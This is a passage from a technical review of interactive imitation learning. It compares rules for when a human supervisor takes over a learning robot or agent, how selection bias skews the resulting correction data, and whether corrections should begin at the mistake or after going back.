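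The person keeps control until the learner's proposed action is close to the person's and the estimated risk is below its median. This rule makes takeovers fewer and longer. The same group's *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) had already extended SafeDAgger to reduce switches of control, since each switch takes time and interrupts the supervisor's other work.

In the main experiment, a person used a keyboard to help a simulated arm pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Every interactive method started from the same 30 demonstrations and ran for 10,000 steps, while behaviour cloning received a similar amount of extra expert data. The counts below come from successful training runs.

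| Method | Takeovers per run | Human actions per run | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | None | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best learner but used more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger, so part of its lead may come from having more data. More data can't explain the whole lead, because the version that used only risk did worse than HG-DAgger despite also having far more human actions.

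Which method takes less human effort depends on how disruptive each takeover is. Hoque and colleagues measure effort as the number of human actions plus $L$ steps of lost time per takeover. By this measure, the effort per run is $43.6+0.88L$ for ThriftyDAgger and $20.3+1.49L$ for HG-DAgger, so ThriftyDAgger takes less effort only if each takeover wastes more than about 38 steps. This measure leaves out the effort of watching the robot, which HG-DAgger also requires during the 97 steps of an average run when the person isn't controlling it.

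A second study measured this burden. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With the automatic rules, ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, they played a card-matching game until a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead. On average, the robots completed 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, and people found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and people found 20.9 pairs. The robots also completed 5.1 tasks with HG-DAgger, even though they had people's full attention. The task counts include tasks completed with human help, so the study shows how well each rule directed people's attention but not what the robots learned.

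ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger used similar numbers of human actions on a physical robot that routed a cable around pegs. ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Copying the supervisor's own rule

Doubt may also stay high after the learner has mastered a situation, so requests continue, and it may be low just before an accident. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) trained a network, AIM, to predict when the expert would step in. The expert first supervises one or two runs and takes over at will. The network learns to score the expert's action in a state −1, and the learner's action +1 if it differs noticeably from the expert's. Training also spreads these scores to other states in the learner's runs, so that a request can come before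 the mistake. As the learner improves, its actions match the expert's more often and their scores fall.

In a driving simulator, AIM's learner reached its destination in 82% of tests, close to the expert's 84%. HG-DAgger's learner succeeded in 61%, EnsembleDAgger's in 60% and ThriftyDAgger's in 58%. Each method had 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. For HG-DAgger, these included steps the expert only watched, so its learner trained on only about 900 expert actions, compared with 1,900 for AIM.

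In the AIM experiments, the experts were neural networks that stepped in whenever their action differed enough from the learner's, so AIM learned to predict a rule the researchers had written. People step in early, late or not at all, for reasons that vary from person to person. Cai and colleagues didn't test whether AIM can predict when people will step in.

### Hesitation between phases of a task

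*MoE-DAgger* relies on the order in which a task's phases should occur. Its robot pushes a cube along a shelf in five phases: approach, alignment, push, withdrawal and return. The policy has one action network for each phase, and a router assigns them weights $p_1,\dots,p_5$ that add up to 1. The router's hesitation is its normalised entropy,

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}p_k\log p_k,$$

which is 0 when one network has all the weight and 1 when the weights are equal.

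High entropy alone is a poor sign that the robot needs help. If the router puts a weight of 0.475 on approach, 0.475 on alignment and spreads the rest evenly, $H$ is 0.567, and the robot is probably just moving from one phase to the next. If the two large weights are on approach and return, $H$ is the same, but the robot is no longer following the order of the task. The program therefore ignores high entropy for up to 1.5 seconds when the weight is split between the current phase and the next one. Otherwise, it calls for help if the average of $H$ over the last five steps stays above a limit for five steps in a row (a quarter of a second). The limit was 0.50 for one shelf and 0.46 for the other. The program also calls for help if a phase change takes too long or the router keeps favouring an earlier phase.

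Each learner below received about 115 seconds of extra human control for the lower shelf and 128 for the upper one, and was tested 50 times on each.

| Source of the extra data | Success, lower shelf | Success, upper shelf |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | 52% | 48% |
| Full demonstrations | 58% | 46% |
| Takeovers at random moments, spread over the phases | 62% | 60% |
| Takeovers on entropy alone | 62% | 52% |
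| Takeovers when a person saw trouble | 72% | 68% |
| Takeovers on ensemble disagreement | 84% | 68% |
| Takeovers on disagreement between successive predictions | 82% | 72% |
| Takeovers on entropy and phase order | 84% | 78% |

Full demonstrations hardly helped, but the same amount of human control helped considerably in well-timed takeovers. The full rule beat human timing by 12 and 10 points, or about 1.5 and 1.1 standard errors, so the difference may be chance. Its lead over the simpler method of comparing successive predictions is even smaller.

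In a replay of 50 runs per shelf, each rule selected 25. With entropy alone, the first request came at a useful moment in none of the selected runs for the lower shelf and one for the upper. Adding phase order raised those counts to 19 and 21. Most of the badly timed requests came at or near the ordinary change from approach to alignment. This timing matters because a takeover at that point replaces the rest of the learner's run. The learner never reaches the later states where it would have failed, so nobody demonstrates what to do there.

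### Sharing the controls

All of these rules put either the person or the learner in charge. In shared autonomy, a system combines their commands continuously, usually to make a robot easier to operate. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation*, describe this as blending:

$$a_{\text{done}}=(1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{user}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{robot}}.$$

This is the earlier formula for a nudge, with the robot's share $\lambda$ in place of $1-\alpha$. After a later user study, Dragan and Srinivasa concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) that $\lambda$ should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

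To help, the robot often has to work out what the user wants. In the standard approach, which *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) follows, the robot has a policy $\pi_g$ for each possible goal $g$. If the user's command resembles the action that $\pi_g$ would take, goal $g$ becomes more probable. The robot's own command is the average over all goals, weighted by their current probabilities $P(g)$:

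$$a_{\text{robot}}=\sum_g P(g)\,\pi_g(s).$$

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) estimate the probability of each goal from the user's past inputs and look for the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. The robot can then help before the user's goal is certain. Users finished tasks faster and with less input than when the robot first predicted a single goal and then blended its actions with theirs. Their opinions were mixed, however, because they gained speed but lost some control.

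Suppose a robot arm estimates a probability of 0.8 that the user wants a cup on the left and 0.2 that they want a bowl on the right. It would move 1 cm to the left for the cup and 1 cm to the right for the bowl, so its own command, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.6 cm to the left. The user wants the bowl and pushes 0.2 cm to the right. With $\lambda=0.5$, the arm averages the two commands and moves 0.2 cm to the left. If the robot's estimate doesn't change, the user has to push 1 cm to the right to move the arm 0.2 cm to the right.

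A recording of the user's command would show a movement five times too large, so a learner that copied it without the assistance would overshoot. The user is responding to both the scene and the robot's behaviour, so the command doesn't cleanly show what they would do alone. The robot also helped produce the state, which the user might never have reached alone. As *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) notes, users usually can't see which goal the robot is pursuing, so they may not know what they are compensating for.

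Developers can instead train on the blended action, which at least produced the recorded effect. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BlenDAgger* with corrections to a learner. The person still decides when to intervene, but the robot carries out a mixture of the person's and the learner's commands. The method needs no list of goals. It increases the person's share when the two commands point in different directions, when the learner is in an unfamiliar state, and when the person pushes harder.

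After five rounds of corrections by two of the researchers, it succeeded more often than HG-DAgger on two real tasks, with 50% against 15% at scooping almonds and 70% against 40% at putting a can in a cupboard. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The robot's share averaged half, and changes of control were 57% smoother. In a simulated coffee task, Smith and colleagues also trained a learner on only the person's part of the command. Its success rates after the first, second and third rounds were 0%, 5% and 23%, compared with 8%, 15% and 27% for training on the blended action. By the third round, the gap was no larger than the variation between training runs.

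Fourteen novices also finished tasks faster with blending, but their workload ratings showed no clear difference. Learners trained on the novices' data improved much less than those trained on the researchers' data. Training on the novices' HG-DAgger data reduced the learner's success at scooping almonds to zero.

### Adding a correction to a running policy

Another way to avoid an abrupt change of control is to leave the original policy running and add a small adjustment:

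$$a_{\text{done}}=a_{\text{base}}+\Delta a.$$

A second network learns the adjustment $\Delta a$, called a residual, from human corrections. In the earlier comparison by Xu and colleagues, a residual trained on gentle pushes did much better than one trained on takeovers, but someone still had to watch the robot.

In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a robot that inserts plugs into sockets detects trouble by touch. Its policy predicts the forces on the gripper as well as the next movements. The robot stops if the measured forces $F$ differ too much from the predicted forces $\hat F$, that is, if $\lVert\hat F-F\rVert_1>c$ for a fixed limit $c$. A person then guides it through a short correction.

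A program bends the preceding part of the robot's path so that it joins the correction smoothly. $\Delta a$ is zero in the training data wherever the original path needs no change, so the residual network learns not to alter normal movements. Huang and colleagues report an average success rate more than 37% higher than that of the methods they compared it with, including behaviour cloning and retraining.

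The alarm doesn't set exactly where the correction starts. In the real experiments, the person first moved the gripper to about 8 cm above the correct socket and demonstrated from there. The demonstrations therefore cover a fresh attempt from a good position, but not how to free a jammed plug.

### What each rule gets demonstrated

| What triggers help | Situations people demonstrate | Likely gaps | Demand on the person |
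|---|---|---|---|
| A person's judgement | Visible trouble and the way out | Mistakes that look normal | Watching every run |
| Predicted disagreement | Any state where the learner would probably act differently | Small differences with large effects | Frequent, short takeovers |
| Ensemble doubt | Unfamiliar states, including harmless ones | Errors that all the networks share | Being on call |
| Novelty or risk | Unfamiliar states and difficult familiar ones | Failures the risk estimate doesn't foresee | Being on call for fewer, longer takeovers |
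| Entropy and phase order | Confusion about the stage of the task | The right phase, badly performed | Being on call, and labelling phases beforehand |
| Unexpected force | Collisions and jams | Errors that involve no unusual contact | Being on call |

Several of these rules would miss the wrong account in the expense claim. If all the networks in an ensemble learned from the same claims, they may all book the hotel to training, so the measured uncertainty stays low. The agent also fills in the form in the right order, so a check on phases finds nothing wrong. *MoE-DAgger* has a similar gap, since its remaining misses are mostly runs in which the robot pushed the cube, but not far enough. A risk estimate could catch the wrong account if someone had recorded earlier claims that failed for the same reason.

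When a demonstration starts also depends on whether a person or an automatic rule decides to take over. A person usually reacts after something has gone wrong, so the recording teaches the agent to recover from mistakes rather than avoid them. A rule that triggers in unfamiliar states can bring the person in before any mistake, so the recording shows the right action in that state. Some of those states would have caused no trouble, and demonstrating them wastes the person's time.

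A person who waits for requests still has to stay available and work out what the robot was doing, and *MoE-DAgger*'s budget doesn't count that effort. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has programs do most of the correcting. Its system trains a robot by reinforcement learning and chooses what controls it: the current policy, a program that steers back towards a recorded success, or a hand-structured routine for the task. The system also makes the policy act alone from time to time, since constant help would hide how good it has become.

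Across five real tasks, a person controlled the robot for 0.77% of the training, compared with 54% under a method in which a person decides when to take over. Average success was 89.7%, compared with 83.7% for that method. Someone still had to be ready to stop the robot, and someone had to supply the routine and the recorded success for each task.

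## What does data from takeovers leave out?

A takeover enters the training data only if somebody notices a problem and acts on it. HG-DAgger trains the learner to copy only the person's actions, so a mistake that nobody notices produces no correction, however often the learner makes it. This is selection bias, because the chance that a state is corrected depends on the state and on who is watching.

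### Forty corrections of one error and ten of another

Let $d(s)$ be how often the learner reaches state $s$ under its own control, and $g(s)$ the probability that the supervisor takes over there. The share of takeovers that begin in $s$ is

$$p(s)=\frac{d(s)\,g(s)}{\sum_{s'}d(s')\,g(s')}.$$

If an expert relabels every state, $g$ is 1 everywhere and the corrections match the learner's visits. With takeovers, the mix depends on $g$.

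Suppose the expense agent makes 150 errors. Fifty are easy to see, such as repeatedly typing a date that the form rejects. The other 100 are subtle, such as charging a hotel to the training account. If the clerk catches 80% of the visible errors and 10% of the subtle ones, the data will contain 40 corrections of visible errors and 10 of subtle ones. Subtle errors are then two-thirds of the agent's errors but only a fifth of the corrections.

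The standard fix is to weight each correction by $1/g(s)$. The 40 visible corrections then count as $40/0.8=50$ and the 10 subtle ones as $10/0.1=100$, which restores the true ratio. But this requires knowing $g$. If the clerk believes that 20% of subtle errors get caught, instead of the true 10%, the subtle corrections count as only $10/0.2=50$ and the two kinds look equally common. If $g$ is zero for some error, weighting can't help because there are no corrections to weight.

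Correct weights also magnify chance variation. If each caught error counts ten times, a clerk who catches 10 subtle errors on average will often catch 7 or 13, making the weighted count 70 or 130 instead of 100. Weighting also doesn't add variety, since ten corrections still cover only ten situations.

### Late reactions, the expert's states and silence

Even when the clerk catches an error, the takeover may start well after it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a supervisor who adds up the errors in a recent window of steps and takes over when the sum passes a threshold. A focused supervisor reacts promptly, while a distracted one responds only to critical errors or not at all. If each wrong step adds 1 to the sum and the threshold is 3, the supervisor takes over after four wrong steps in a row. With a three-step window, the sum can't pass 3, so the supervisor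 would never react to a small error, however long it lasted.

How long people wait also varies from person to person. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when a robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Experienced operators tended to leave the robot alone until they saw inefficiency or failure. Participants in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) often waited until the end of the task. Two supervisors watching the same learner can therefore produce differently skewed datasets.

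A written rule can make the timing of takeovers more consistent. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that timing significantly affected how well training converged, and it gives a protocol for the operator to follow. The operator guides the first three to five runs in full. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, the operator lets the run time out. If this happens twice in the same place, the operator steps in on the next run at the point where the deviation began. The same operator supervised all the training, so the study did not test whether the protocol reduces differences between operators.

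Most states in a takeover result from the expert's own actions, so if the learner trains on every recorded action, longer corrections add more training data and change the mix again. For example, if the clerk's 40 visible corrections take 5 actions each and the 10 subtle ones take 15 each, the data contain 200 actions from visible corrections and 150 from subtle ones.

When nobody takes over at a step, the person may have approved of the learner's action, looked away, or watched an error without recognising it. The log is the same in all three cases. Excluding the steps the clerk performed, the 150 claims contain 2,950 steps without a takeover, and only 100 of them are errors. Treating all of these steps as approved would be right about 97% of the time, but it would also approve 90 of the 100 subtle errors.

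### What eight supervisors reacted to

Many simulated supervisors take over in response to a single bad action. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked whether people do the same, using the eight people whose takeovers they had compared with ordinary demonstrations. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned by reinforcement learning, watching two camera views and steering with a 3D mouse when they took over. People controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs.

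For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and its value function $V^*(s)$, which is higher the closer a state is to success. They then compared the robot's action with the best available action. The ratio of the two actions' values was nearly the same at takeovers as at other moments, so a bad action alone did not explain why people stepped in. Recent progress better distinguished takeovers from other moments. For every participant and task, people tended to take over after a stretch in which $V^*$ had levelled off or fallen.

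The finding complicates the repair by weighting. If $g$ depends on the last few seconds as well as the current state, two visits to the same state can have different chances of a correction, so the weights have to account for the history. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* also concluded that people's decisions depend on the preceding movement. The finding also suggests that the data will miss errors that don't disrupt the agent's pace. For example, after the agent books the hotel to the wrong account, it keeps entering receipts at its usual speed, so a clerk who watches for stalls doesn't notice the mistake.

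In the earlier comparison with demonstrations, the takeovers were often poor. In 83.0% of them, the robot moved away from the goal or approached it more slowly than it would have under the reference policy. People also tended to choose actions that differed from those the robot eventually settled on and had lower estimated values. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this difference to tasks having several solutions. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality.

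From these results they built a simulated supervisor whose chance of taking over at time $t$ is

$$g=\beta+(\alpha-\beta)\,\mathbf 1[\Delta_k<\delta],\qquad \Delta_k=V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k}).$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the robot's progress over the last $k$ steps. The chance of a takeover is $\alpha$ when progress is below the threshold $\delta$ and $\beta$ when it isn't, and both probabilities come from the human data. A search over many combinations gave $k=9$ and $\delta=-0.158$. Because $\delta$ is negative, a robot that stands still isn't below the threshold. The fitted model therefore detects a clear loss of progress, which is narrower than the stalled progress the paper describes.

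The model predicted human takeovers better than two alternatives did, but not well.

| Simulated supervisor | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Reacts to a single bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Reacts to recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

More than four in five of its predicted takeovers didn't happen. The paper describes both the data used to choose $k$ and $\delta$ and the data used in this test as held out, but doesn't specify whether they were separate.

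In a second test, the researchers checked whether the simulated supervisor could stand in for people when comparing learning methods. Four people supervised the training of six methods on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The researchers ranked the methods by final success, then repeated the training with each simulated supervisor. The progress model produced the same ranking as the human supervisors (a rank correlation of 1.0). The order changed with the other two simulated supervisors. For example, HG-DAgger did relatively well when the supervisor reacted to single bad actions.

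Two rankings of six methods have a 1 in 720 chance of matching exactly at random, so the match is unlikely to be pure luck. But a ranking ignores the size of the differences, and two of the six methods were versions of the paper's own method. The test involved four people and two tasks, so a different group could have ranked closely matched methods differently.

The main study was limited to eight participants who already knew how to operate robots, and to simulated tasks that each had a fixed starting pose and goal. According to the paper, participants stepped in when they judged the robot to be failing or making "insufficient progress". If their instructions used the same words, the central finding partly reflects what the researchers asked them to do.

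### Copying the steps that nobody corrected

HG-DAgger avoids misreading silence by discarding it, but this can make a policy forget what it already did well. Intervention-weighted regression, the method behind the strongest results in the threading and coffee-machine experiments, keeps the learner's own steps. Mandlekar and colleagues put the person's actions in one dataset, $\mathcal D_I$, and the learner's in another, $\mathcal D_R$, and draw equally from both. The policy minimises

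$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D_I}\lVert\pi_\theta(s)-a\rVert^2+\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D_R}\lVert\pi_\theta(s)-a\rVert^2 .$$

With 1,000 human actions and 9,000 of the learner's, each human action counts nine times as much as each of the learner's, so the two groups have equal weight. Including the learner's actions keeps the new policy close to the old one, so the new policy still reaches the places where the corrections apply.

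Mandlekar and colleagues justify the extra weight with a claim about $g$, that the timing of takeovers shows where a task is hard. They argue that manipulation tasks have bottlenecks, such as fitting a coffee pod into its holder, where only a precise sequence of movements works. People take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. To isolate the effect of the weighting, they trained on each of three threading datasets with and without equal shares. Equal shares raised success by 7.3, 10.0 and 1.3 points.

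This weighting leaves visible mistakes overrepresented among the corrections. The clerk's 40 corrections of visible mistakes and 10 of subtle ones all get the same extra weight, so the ratio stays at 4 to 1. The learner also copies its own uncorrected errors. Even if the clerk had replaced the wrong action itself in all 10 subtle cases, those corrections at nine times the weight would only balance the 90 errors that went through.

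*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026), a report on a two-armed robot that folded clothes in a 2026 competition, leaves out the steps most likely to contain the cause of a takeover. The person's actions get the highest sampling weight, and the robot's steps far from any takeover get a low one. The weight falls gradually to zero over the five seconds before a takeover, so that the robot does not learn to repeat the movements that led to trouble. At 20 steps per second, this reduces the weight of about 100 steps per takeover.

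The entry came second in the final on real robots, with 865 points to the winner's 895. Larchenko ran no test without the discount, so we can't tell from the placing how much it helped. The weights also assume that human corrections are good, which the scores from Teegavarapu and colleagues call into question. Larchenko introduced another selection effect by concentrating on the hardest starting states. Those in the final were mostly easier than expected, and Larchenko suspects that more clean folds from easy positions would have scored higher.

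### Penalising what came before the takeover

A learner can also treat a takeover as evidence against its own preceding actions. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that learns both from takeovers and from periods when the human does not intervene, and *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis. The researchers point out that a learner trained only on recoveries may copy them perfectly and still have no incentive to avoid the situations that require them.

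Their method, EIL, learns a cost $Q_\theta(s,a)$ for each action and picks the cheapest. The data impose three conditions, with $B$ as the boundary between acceptable and bad:

- $Q_\theta(s,a)\le B$ for the learner's actions that drew no takeover, which count as good enough.
- $Q_\theta(s,a)>B$ for its last actions before a takeover.
- $Q_\theta(s,a)<Q_\theta(s,a')$ for each action $a$ the person took and every alternative $a'$.

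The training loss adds up how far $Q_\theta$ violates each condition. So when the human doesn't intervene, the loss limits the cost of an action without requiring the learner to copy it. In the experiments with a small driving robot, the 15 steps before a takeover, about 3 metres of driving, counted as bad. The robot plans 15 steps ahead, so it had usually been heading for the bad state for that long.

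On a sharp right turn with a human supervisor, EIL needed 311 steps of human control before it stopped colliding, and HG-DAgger needed 223. Behaviour cloning still collided after 1,680 steps of demonstration. HG-DAgger needed the least human control, but its final policy weaved because its data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. Its steering scored 0.0217 for jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver.

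The supervisor in this experiment had practised stepping in consistently. In a racing game, Spencer and colleagues used a program that often gave very different scores to similar-looking states. Some bad states therefore counted as good, and both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving early. Spencer and colleagues take this to indicate how a novice supervisor might affect the data.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, reduce the signal to a single number. The step just before a takeover earns a reward of −1 and every other step earns 0. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to maximise its expected total reward,

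$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later penalties count less. It never has to assume that the person's actions are good, only that people tend to step in when the learner acts badly. Reinforcement learning can also pass the penalty back to earlier steps, which helps with late reactions. If the clerk takes over in $s_{20}$, the −1 falls on step 19. With $\gamma=0.99$, it still counts as −0.88 from step 6, where the mistake happened. The harmless steps in between share the blame until other runs show that they can end without a takeover.

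In theory, this learner can outperform its supervisor. Let $V^*$ be the value of the best policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ that of the person's own actions, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ that of the policy the person uses as a yardstick when judging the robot. Under assumptions that include a person whose own actions would not trigger a takeover, the learner falls short of the best policy by at most

$$\min\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\;V^*-V^{\text{exp}}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

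where $\delta$ is the loss of value the person tolerates and $\epsilon$ is the learner's rate of disagreement with the two policies. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only $V^*-V^{\text{exp}}$. A supervisor who drives badly but judges driving well can therefore teach more through the timing of takeovers than through the takeovers themselves.

Simulation results supported this. On a hopping task, a supervisor that scored about 15% of the reference level trained a learner that scored 108% of it, while HG-DAgger's learner reached 25%. Timing mattered on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, where average success was 77.8% when the supervisor took over in response to bad actions and 35.1% when it took over at random. With a person supervising a real robot arm, the learner fitted a peg into a tight hole in every test after six rounds, or about 20 minutes.

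These simulated supervisors compared the value of the robot's action with that of their own, a behaviour Teegavarapu and colleagues didn't find in people. In their ranking test, where four people supervised the six methods, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed, though it might have learned with more steps.

Methods that penalize takeovers have more trouble correcting errors that nobody sees. If the clerk never notices the wrong account, an agent that always makes this error gets the same reward as one that never does. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) makes the broader point that different policies may avoid takeovers, and that some supervisors' takeovers are more informative than others'. Its method uses takeovers to improve an existing policy, but does not treat their absence as proof of success.

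Q-OIL, the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, does nearly the reverse of RLIF. It gives a small bonus to steps taken during a takeover, as a hint about where to explore. A naive version would teach the robot to get into trouble, because the bonus would also raise the value of the actions that led to the takeover. Q-OIL therefore learns two value functions. One sees only the task's reward. The other adds the bonus $b$ and takes all future value from the first, with the training target

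$$r+b\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{takeover}]+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

The bonus therefore applies only to the takeover steps. As takeovers become rarer, it has less influence, and the task's reward increasingly determines what the policy learns. The policy also learns to copy the person's actions, but with a small weight of about 0.1.

In tests on a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of 30 trials at putting a bottle into a backpack's side pocket and in 70% of 10 trials at pouring coffee beans. A version without the bonus succeeded in 0% and 30%, even though people had controlled the robot for a larger share of its training. Unlike RLIF, Q-OIL needs a separate signal of whether the task succeeded, so an error the person misses can still lower the reward if that signal detects it.

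### Modelling the decision to step in

*MILE* estimates $g$ and the policy together. Its model assumes that a person compares their own action $a$ with what they expect the robot to do, and steps in if the difference is worth the effort:

$$\Pr(\text{takeover}\mid s,a)=\Phi\Big(Q(s,a)-\mathbb E_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a')\big]-c\Big).$$

Here $Q$ is the value of an action, $\hat\pi$ is the person's mental model of the robot, $c$ is the penalty for stepping in, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability, with $\Phi(0)=0.5$. Suppose $c=1$ and the robot reaches quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. If the person's own action is better by 2, the chance of a takeover is 84%. For a plastic jar, the difference might be 0.2, and the chance drops to 21%.

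One network represents the policy and another represents the mental model. The loss gives equal weight to predicting whether the person took over at each step and predicting the person's action when they did. A step without a takeover therefore counts as evidence that the person saw little to gain from taking over, which is weaker than evidence that the robot's action was right.

*MILE* reached 80% success on a real robot that fits a block through a matching hole after four rounds of three runs each, while the imitation methods it was compared with barely improved. In a study of ten people, its model also predicted takeovers better than a plain network trained on earlier rounds. The simulated tests are weaker evidence because the simulated people decided when to step in using the same formula that *MILE* fits.

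The model uses only the current state and assumes that people know how the robot will behave. *MILE* acknowledges both limits. The evidence on stalled progress is relevant to the first, and the second matters for subtle errors. A clerk who trusts the agent to choose the right account expects to gain nothing by stepping in, so the formula gives a low chance of a takeover even when the agent chooses the wrong one. The lack of a takeover is then better evidence that the clerk trusts the agent than that the account is right.

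The methods differ most in what they do with the learner's own steps.

| Method | Learner's steps far from a takeover | Steps just before it | The person's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discarded | Discarded | Copied |
| Intervention-weighted regression | Copied | Copied | Copied with extra weight |
| Larchenko's weights | Copied with low weight | Weight falls to zero over 5 seconds | Copied with the highest weight |
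| EIL | Scored as good enough | Last 15 scored as bad | Preferred to alternatives |
| RLIF | Reward of 0 | Last step gets −1 | Reward of 0 |
| Q-OIL | Task reward only | Task reward only | Bonus and light copying |
| *MILE* | Evidence of little to gain | Evidence of little to gain | Copied, and evidence of much to gain |

### When the skew is useful

Weighting by $1/g$ treats the learner's own mix of errors as the ideal. Mandlekar and colleagues' argument about bottlenecks implies instead that more damaging errors should count for more. If $c(s)$ is the damage done by leaving an error in state $s$ uncorrected, the training data should follow $d(s)c(s)$. Takeovers provide this mix without weighting if $g$ is proportional to $c$. The clerk is eight times as likely to catch a visible error as a subtle one, so the 4 to 1 ratio is right if a visible error does eight times as much damage.

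When a robot threads a rod through a ring, the most obvious mistakes may also be the most serious, since missing the ring is easy to see and makes the task fail. In office work, the opposite can be true. An agent that retypes a rejected date is easy to catch but wastes only a few seconds, whereas a wrong account is easy to miss and ends up in the company's books.

Experiments give only modest support for the idea that the skew is useful. Luo and colleagues showed that the timing of takeovers can carry a great deal of information, but their supervisors were programmed to recognise bad actions. Mandlekar and colleagues chose tasks with bottlenecks and didn't compare human timing with takeovers at random moments. *MoE-DAgger* made that comparison, and human timing did better by only about one standard error on each shelf.

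A project can estimate its own $g$ by having a second person review a random sample of complete runs, including those with no takeover. If a second clerk reviews 15 of the 150 claims, those 15 should contain about 10 subtle errors, of which the first clerk caught about one. One catch in ten is a poor estimate of $g$, compatible with anything from under 1% to about 45%. But the second clerk also provides the right action for the nine errors the first clerk missed, which nearly doubles the number of corrections for subtle errors. The review only works if the second clerk can see what the first could not, for example by checking each line against the company's rules.

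## Should a correction begin at the mistake, before it, or after going back?

A clerk who finds the hotel entered under the wrong account can change that line and continue with the claim, or return the form to its state before the hotel entry and do that step correctly. Both produce a correct claim, but they give the agent different examples to copy, and one may be much easier to learn from.

### Two ways out of a failed state

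*RaC*, by Hu and colleagues, classifies a person's actions after a takeover at step $t$ by the state they end in. The actions form a recovery segment if they end in a state like those that full demonstrations visit up to step $t$, and a corrective segment if they end in a state that demonstrations visit only after step $t$.

In the expense claim, a clerk who takes over in $s_7$ might first delete the hotel line. This is a recovery segment, because it returns the form to how it looked in $s_6$. The clerk then performs a corrective segment by entering the hotel under travel and going on to the taxi. If the clerk instead changes the account in place and then enters the taxi, there is only a corrective segment, and it starts from a form that doesn't appear in any ordinary demonstration.

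*RaC* gives its operators two rules:

1. Return to a familiar state, then complete the current part of the task.
2. End the whole run as soon as the takeover ends.

Without the first rule, people mostly continue the task instead of going back. On a simulated assembly task, operators who could choose freely recorded between three and ten frames of correction for every frame of recovery, and the share of recovery fell in later rounds. With the rule, the ratio of correction to recovery stayed between 1:1 and 2:1. Ordinary demonstrations contain even less recovery. In a 1% sample of DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, Hu and colleagues found a recovery in 3.68% of the recordings and a correction in 16.58%.

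Operators also need to know which states are familiar. To help them, the software overlays the camera picture with a heat map of the robot's gripper positions in the original demonstrations. The map covers only the grippers, so the operator still has to judge whether the objects are in a familiar arrangement.

The second rule is to end the run after the takeover. If the robot continues, it reaches the later stages with the person's help, and the states it encounters there may differ from the ones it will reach alone. Stopping also keeps takeovers short, so the clerk can correct more claims with the same number of actions. The drawback is that later stages get no new data until the learner reaches them unaided. If a task has five stages and the learner completes each in half of its attempts, it reaches the last stage in only one run out of 16.

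*RePO-VLA* (2026), another training method for robots, drops the failed part of a run and presents the corrective part as a new episode, so the learner trains on the recovery but not on the movements that led to the mistake.

### Why going back may be easier to learn

When a robot starts to insert a hanger into a shirt, the shirt can lie in many positions on the table, and the hanger can be almost anywhere above it. The insertion succeeds only if the hanger enters the collar at the right place and angle. Pulling the hanger back therefore takes much less precision than inserting it, and Hu and colleagues expect a robot to need less data to learn it. Pulling back also returns the robot to a state that its original demonstrations cover well. If the robot has to continue from a half-failed insertion, it must instead learn a precise movement from a state it has rarely seen.

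Going back also allows another attempt. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and $r$ the chance that the robot gets back to a good starting state after a failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success within $k$ attempts is

$$P_k=p\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\big[(1-p)\,r\big]^i .$$

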